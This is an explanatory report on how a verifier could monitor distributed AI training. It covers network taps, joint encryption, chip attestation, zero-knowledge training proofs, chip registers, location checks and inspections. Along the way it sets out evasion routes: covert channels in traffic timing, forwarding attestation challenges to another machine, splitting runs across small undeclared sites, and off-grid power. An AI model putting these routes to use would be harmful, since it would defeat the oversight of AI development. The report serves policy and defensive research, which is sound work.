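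The facility also needs the exact weights for each sampled step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that operators keep the weights from recent steps and delete older ones. In the example, 100 full checkpoints would take 800 terabytes and cover only the last 17 minutes of training, so the verifier would have to announce its choice soon after taking a sample.

A splitter passively observes traffic, so unlike a gateway it cannot close covert channels by overwriting packet headers or evening out the gaps between packets. Random sampling could therefore give useful evidence about how most of a link's traffic is used, but it is a weak defence against someone secretly sending a model out of the site.

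### One perimeter around several sites

The verifier could also treat all the sites in a run as one site and inspect only the traffic that leaves the group. Gradients would count as internal traffic, so nobody would have to record them, and a message hidden in a gradient would stay within the group.

Guards could watch the cables between neighbouring buildings, but not 1,000 kilometres of fibre. Traffic between distant sites would therefore need to be encrypted so that the operator could not decrypt it outside the perimeter. No source proposes jointly controlled encryption for this purpose, so what follows is an inference from equipment designed for other uses.

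The two layers of encryption described earlier, one controlled by the operator and one by the verifier, would meet this need. The verifier's devices would handle only data that the operator had already encrypted, so the verifier could not use them to steal the model.

The verifier's devices would also have to send equal-sized packets at a constant rate, filled with padding when there was no data to send. Otherwise the operator could vary the timing or volume of its traffic to send a message that an accomplice on the line could read without breaking the encryption.

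Encrypting and decrypting the traffic takes little computing power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on devices that govern AI chips, estimates that a strong standard cipher takes about 75 operations per byte. If the example sites synchronise at every step, handling the average traffic at one site would take about 1% of the capacity of a single H100 GPU. Peak traffic needs more hardware. Some modern network cards can encrypt 800 gigabits per second, so if the whole exchange had to finish in half a second, each party would need 27 of them for each direction. If the sites exchanged data every 500 steps instead, one card could be enough.

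Guarding the equipment is likely to be harder than buying it. The verifier's keys would have to stay secret at every site, because an operator that extracted them at one end of a link could read its copies of that link's traffic. Training would stop if the verifier's devices failed, and an operator might fear that the verifier would switch them off deliberately.

With the perimeter, premises 1, 2 and 4 would hold about as well as they do for a single site, but premise 3 would be no stronger. The verifier would still need checkpoints and internal taps to find out what the group was training, and the sites could secretly train a second model together if they had spare computing time.

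### Chips that attest to their own work

Attestation moves the checks from the cables to the chips, so in principle the distance between sites doesn't matter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version of the FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip. In this version, all data going into or out of the chip passes through a component called an *interlock*, which the processor can monitor. A group of such chips would form a cluster as follows:

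1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each processor asks an outside authority for permission to contact the devices on its list. The authority can set limits on bandwidth or time, and returns the devices' public keys.
3. Each processor creates a random key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key so that only the approved devices can read it, and sends it to them.
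4. The approved devices use the key to decrypt what they receive.

An undeclared chip could not join the cluster without an approved key, and anyone who copied traffic from the fibre could not read it. The processors could also count operations across the cluster without counting any twice. A verifier that trusted the count would not need to re-run the training.

In a simpler version, the processors would look up public keys in a local table, without asking an authority. Ansari also considers requiring several governments to sign for a run before it could start, but rates this more ambitious idea as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

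In this design, each device uses one key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read everything the sender transmits, or impersonate the sender. This weakness matters more as clusters grow. The report suggests having senders occasionally sign a record of what they have sent, which would expose impersonation but not eavesdropping.

Any equipment that has to read the data also needs a trusted processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes this point about network switches that add up gradients. It would also apply to the syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo, which runs on ordinary processors and may be at a site with no AI chips.

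According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and is the first product to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance close to that of unencrypted operation, and Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production. This newest hardware makes Ansari's April 2026 statement, which cited a 2025 source, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs on several GPUs out of date.

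A rack is still a small part of a training run. Two sites with 10,000 GPUs each would together have about 278 such racks, and the verifier would need to know that all the racks and the switches between them belonged to the same declared run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists remote attestation of a machine whose parts are spread out or of different types as an open problem.

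Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, gave a talk in June on attesting to whole racks and on the company's method for linking several machines. They said that standards are inconsistent across the industry and that separate parts are hard to bind into one system. Without such binding, a machine that would fail a check could forward it to a genuine machine elsewhere and return that machine's answer. Long delays are normal between distant sites, so a slow reply would be less suspicious there than inside a rack. Checking the location of chips could make this forwarding harder.

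Other services combine statements from different makers' chips. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes an Intel service that can check an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU together, independently of the cloud company that owns them. This may reassure a cloud customer, but a government that distrusts the United States would still be relying on Intel and Nvidia, which are both American companies.

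These products also attest mainly to which software a machine loaded. The operator can sign a log of the data that the machine loads afterward, but can also run other software that produces no log. The verifier would then have to account for the time that the log doesn't cover.

The verifier has to trust that the chips resist tampering, because the operator owns them and can attack them in private. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that states can probably break the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. At the time of that report, only four devices held the highest rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant security hardware, and none was an AI chip.

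Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, and putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible. They hope this duplication would raise the overhead only from about 5% to 10%.

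They would also have international staff watch the factories and test one finished device in every 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. With 10,000, enough to fill one site in the example, the chance would be 99.995%. But a single compromised device might be enough to leak a model, and it would have a 99.9% chance of not being tested. Random testing is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing a theft.

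Ansari says FlexHEG-based verification still requires research and development. For metering built into chips, Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to put enough of the new chips into use, or about 5.5 to 8 years in all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect verification-grade chips to take 6 to 10 years. In the meantime, Aarne and Petrie propose that governments register existing AI chips that lack the mechanism. The verifier would have to monitor those chips by other means.

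Replacing network cards would be faster than replacing AI chips. A card sits on the path between servers and can read the memory of the chips it serves. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security barrier between customers. But large cloud companies would have to give up or adapt their existing network systems. A card also cannot monitor traffic that stays on the fast links inside a rack.

Liu and Sharma tested their system for attested training in software, using models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Some runs divided the data or the model among several GPUs. The 671-billion-parameter example is more than 300 times the size of the largest model they tested.

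### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator convince a verifier that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private data it used. Checking the proof would not require a secure facility that holds the operator's model, and neither party would have to trust the other's chips.

The obstacle has always been how much computation a proof takes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured how long it takes to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof took 5,000 times as long as the step itself with an input of 64 tokens, and 11,100 times as long with 2,048 tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof for the longer input took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

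The software is also immature. In one program for proving inference that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the values of the model's weights without making the proof fail.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a cheaper design in June 2026. Earlier systems convert a model's calculations into a form of arithmetic that suits the proof. The new design would verify the rounding that GPUs actually do, and would prove only a random sample of the results:

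1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that commits it to a private specification of the model and procedure, the starting weights and the dataset.
2. The verifier picks some of the data at random, and the operator proves that it ran one training step on that data as specified.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. Taps hash the traffic between servers, which gives the verifier evidence that the operator did not produce by itself.
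4. After the operator can no longer change these hashes, the verifier chooses a step and some random entries in its results.
5. The operator re-runs the step on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the specification.

Checking 4,605 entries would leave a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affected at least 1% of a set of results. Each proof could also update a running total of operations, and the operator could not produce a valid proof once the total passed an agreed limit.

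For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' calculations repeatable. The proofs themselves would be cheap by comparison:

| What the operator proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | about 20 seconds | $12 |
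| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| A whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

About 10,600 proofs, nearly all of single operations, would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the cost of a $100 million run. Baker and colleagues earlier reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one is for a design that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of repeatable calculations on eight GPUs but estimated much of the rest. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the full backward pass of a language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, even for a model with only a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing one the riskiest step in their plan and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol.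 If everything goes well, they expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

The design covers only the pre-training of *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it would exclude the 671-billion-parameter example and many leading models.

**Proofs across sites.** Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list multi-site training as an open problem. They assume the verifier has a tap on every link between servers, which is difficult to arrange when different parties control parts of the network. The protocol would also have to reconcile hashes from several sites despite delays and clock differences, and handle false hashes submitted by a site.

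If this problem is solved, proofs could address the false updates that a verifier cannot detect by replaying one site's share. Site B would prove that its update came from its declared training, and site A would prove that it used the same update. Neither site would have to show the verifier its weights. This is an inference from how the design links one step to the next, and nobody has worked out the details.

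Low-communication training would complicate the proofs. The specification would have to include the outer optimiser and any compression. Proving in full an update that depends on 500 steps would also take about 146 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $7 million, if each step took as much time and money as in the 405-billion-parameter estimate. The verifier would therefore have to rely on samples.

A verifier that tapped only the links between sites would also lose a simple check on the length of the run. In the published design, taps count the exchanges between servers, and the verifier uses the count to work out how many steps the operator has run. If sites synchronise every 500 steps, a tap on the link between them would record one exchange for every 500 steps, and the verifier could not tell whether the operator had run 500 steps or 5,000 between exchanges. The verifier would need taps inside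 each site to count the steps.

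## Finding sites that nobody declared

A verifier can install taps only at sites it knows about, so no tap records any part of a run that takes place entirely at undeclared sites. Comparing hashes from both ends of a link can expose an undeclared site that sends updates to a declared one, but not a group of undeclared sites that exchange data only with one another.

This gap matters less when a large run needs one large building. At the speed per GPU assumed earlier, performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 GPUs, which draw more than 30 megawatts and are hard to hide in one place. Low-communication training lets an operator divide the same work among smaller buildings. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a determined developer could exceed every compute threshold in existing or proposed rules while keeping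 each site below every proposed registration threshold. This would cost more than using a single data centre. To find such sites, a verifier has to track chips, money and people instead of data.

### What gives a site away

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites get smaller. They measure a site's size in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match its computing speed.

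Satellite images work well for finding sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts. Sites this large need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, but the result has a physical explanation, since smaller sites can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and offices.

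Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to look at each one. Even at this size, a steady load could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. A site that draws 100 kilowatts is one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. A government could also keep a site out of grid records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

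All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be hard to hide. Their 10,000 figure for sites that nobody is hiding comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Monitoring internet traffic looks less promising. Most of it is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data passes and where it goes. Rahman doubts that this would reveal low-communication training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes slightly better prospects for detecting "compute structuring", in which a customer divides a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The companies might notice the pattern in data volumes and internet addresses, but only if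 they shared information with one another.

### Registering chips

A chip register gives every AI chip an identifier and records its owner, its location, and the dates when it is transferred or destroyed. Ansari compares this to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. A register is especially useful against multi-site training because spreading a run across sites wastes computing power, so the operator needs more chips than it would in one cluster. It has to keep all of them off the register or explain what they are doing.

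*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest registration threshold. Its draft treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cluster threshold in the 2023 US executive order was more than 6,000 times as high. Under the treaty, owners would have 120 days to register their chips and would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring any. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

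Governments could start with a more limited measure. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that the US export-control agency use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. This would help track chips abroad but would not produce a register of chips inside the United States.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused.

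Chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, gives locations for about 15% of the chips.

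A million chips is 5% of the total. The 32,000 GPUs needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days are 0.16%. A register could therefore be 99% complete and still miss enough chips for a large run, even if the run needed several times as many because they were scattered across sites. The danger is somewhat smaller than this suggests, since the missing chips probably belong to many different owners.

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips a register might miss. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents. That would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

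Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods give broadly similar results, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, so its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

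### Checking where a chip is

A register is more useful if the verifier can check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

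d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China.

If a chip replies quickly, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But a slow reply does not prove that someone has moved the chip, because a congested network could also delay the reply. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite positioning has problems too, because GPS signals can be faked and often cannot get through a data centre's walls.

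*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses whether each tracking method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections passed all four tests. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software and GPS each failed at least one. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the timing servers and that inspectors follow up suspicious results.

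CSET thinks governments could afford such a system, but calls the cost "non-trivial" and says people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

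The US Congress has been considering adding a requirement of this kind, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do it. This is Foster's account of a conversation. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

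Even if timing a chip's replies locates it well enough for export controls, the method may be too coarse for a treaty. Export officials need to know which country a chip is in, whereas a treaty verifier needs to know which building. An uncertainty of one millisecond in the round-trip time corresponds to 150 kilometres, so a chip could pass the test from an undeclared building near its registered site. The verifier could put a landmark server inside the registered site, but to place a chip within a kilometre, it would have to measure the round-trip time, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply, to within about 7 microseconds.

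Location checks also depend on the chip's key staying secret, which is doubtful when the owner can take the chip apart. Many chips already in use cannot run the checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips remain useful. Still, if many registered chips stopped replying, the authorities would know to investigate.

### Counting memory as well as speed

Registration thresholds have so far measured only how fast a group of chips can compute. Speed determines how long training takes, but memory limits the size of the model that a site can train. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can stay below a speed threshold and still hold a fairly large model.

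Rahman therefore proposes that owners register any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Rahman estimates that an evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. Evasion would still be possible, but it would involve more purchases, buildings and staff that investigators might notice.

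Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users, because research workstations and standard servers with eight H100s fall well below the limit. But the burden will grow as owners replace their equipment, because eight of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks would exceed both the speed and the memory limits.

### Informants, purchases and inspections

A scattered run needs people to buy, install and repair chips in many places, and any of them could report it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them will report it is 18% with 20 people and 95% with 300. Assuming independence can overstate the verifier's chances, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

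Rewarding informants might improve the odds of finding undeclared sites. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill also offers them confidentiality and protection against retaliation, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. It does not cover unauthorised training runs, for which Rahman suggests a similar programme.

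Purchase records could also help find undeclared sites. Banks and regulators already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and they could look for chip buyers who do the same. Rahman thinks this would work well against private companies, since a large training run spread across many sites requires tens of millions to billions of dollars of hardware.

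Investigators have had mixed success against chip smuggling. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has traced restricted chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, but it also finds that the chips are still getting through. Financial records would help even less against a government that controls its own banks.

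When investigators suspect a site, someone has to visit it at short notice. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the only audits among the options in the March 2026 version of the bill are "periodic". Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of a visit can move the chips first.

Rahman cites the precedent of the United States and Russia, which began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in 2011 under a treaty that allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Those inspectors visited declared bases, and finding undeclared sites is much harder. Suppose inspectors make 18 random visits a year to a list of 10,000 buildings that might hold AI chips. If 10 of the buildings hide part of a training run, the inspectors have about a 2% chance of finding one within a year. If 100 do, the chance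 is 17%. Inspectors therefore need good leads from the register or from informants. One discovery could expose other sites, but Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time because some training methods can continue after losing a few machines.

Governments may also disagree about how many inspections to allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed did not cover underground tests.

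Daley argues that this kind of bargain will be difficult for AI because the access that reassures one side can expose the other side's secrets. This is a particular problem at undeclared sites, because inspectors acting on a mistaken suspicion may enter a military laboratory that has nothing to do with AI.

### How the measures compare

Rahman rates how well each measure would work against multi-site training:

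| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory threshold | medium | medium | low |
| Short-notice inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Caps on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

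Rahman recommends the first four measures and rejects the last two. The caps in the table would apply to ordinary internet connections, so their rating is of little use for judging bandwidth limits inside registered data centres. All the ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a team that was trying to hide a run.

No measure in the table rates above medium against a state. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about methods that rely on people. They think whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence could each help find hidden sites, and they count each among the six layers that could be enough alone. This is hard to reconcile with Rahman's low rating for whistleblowers against states. They may differ partly because Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, which usually involve many people. Baker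 and colleagues also say that intelligence agencies may be able to work without the other side's cooperation, but that third parties would find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

Inspections are already possible, and Ansari rates chip registers and software-based location checks as near-term. But in 2025 Kryś and colleagues said that work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring their workloads was moving too slowly to prevent compute structuring.

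### Will controlling chips keep working?

*Compute governance* means regulating AI through the chips it needs. Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, the detectability of large runs "could erode within a decade". The most sceptical view Ansari reports is Mueller's, that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that a government could regulate it only by controlling the world's computing infrastructure. Mueller considers such control unrealistic at best.

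Some evidence supports Ansari's concern. Among models trained over the internet, Covenant-72B in 2026 used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so it may eventually be possible to train a dangerous model at a site that satellites cannot pick out. But Covenant-72B still used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Rahman's simulation extrapolates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, and its largest cases involve up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ operations.

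Kryś and colleagues reach a different conclusion from the same trend. They expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where developers can put their chips but does not reduce the number they need. Koopmanschap and Barten add that chip production is unlikely to spread to many more companies in the next few years. A secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the sites it supplied.

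*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. It also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million of them through front companies. Having one dominant supplier makes sales easier to monitor, but that supplier may still not know who its customers are.

The concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari cites assessments of that industry that range from "generations behind" in key areas to near parity with recent Western designs. Export controls lose their force if China can make enough good chips itself, but a treaty could still work if China let inspectors into its factories.

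The two sides partly address different questions. Ansari's warning is mainly about recognising large runs from the outside, and the case for continued control mainly about tracking chips. Runs could become harder to see while chips remained just as hard to make. Rahman takes a middle position, arguing that existing technical measures are insufficient but that registers, informants, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make scattered runs detectable again.

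Hidden chips become harder to find with each year that a register is delayed. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Once a register was working, the chips it had missed would gradually break down or fall behind newer ones, but better training methods would let their owners do more with the ones that still worked.
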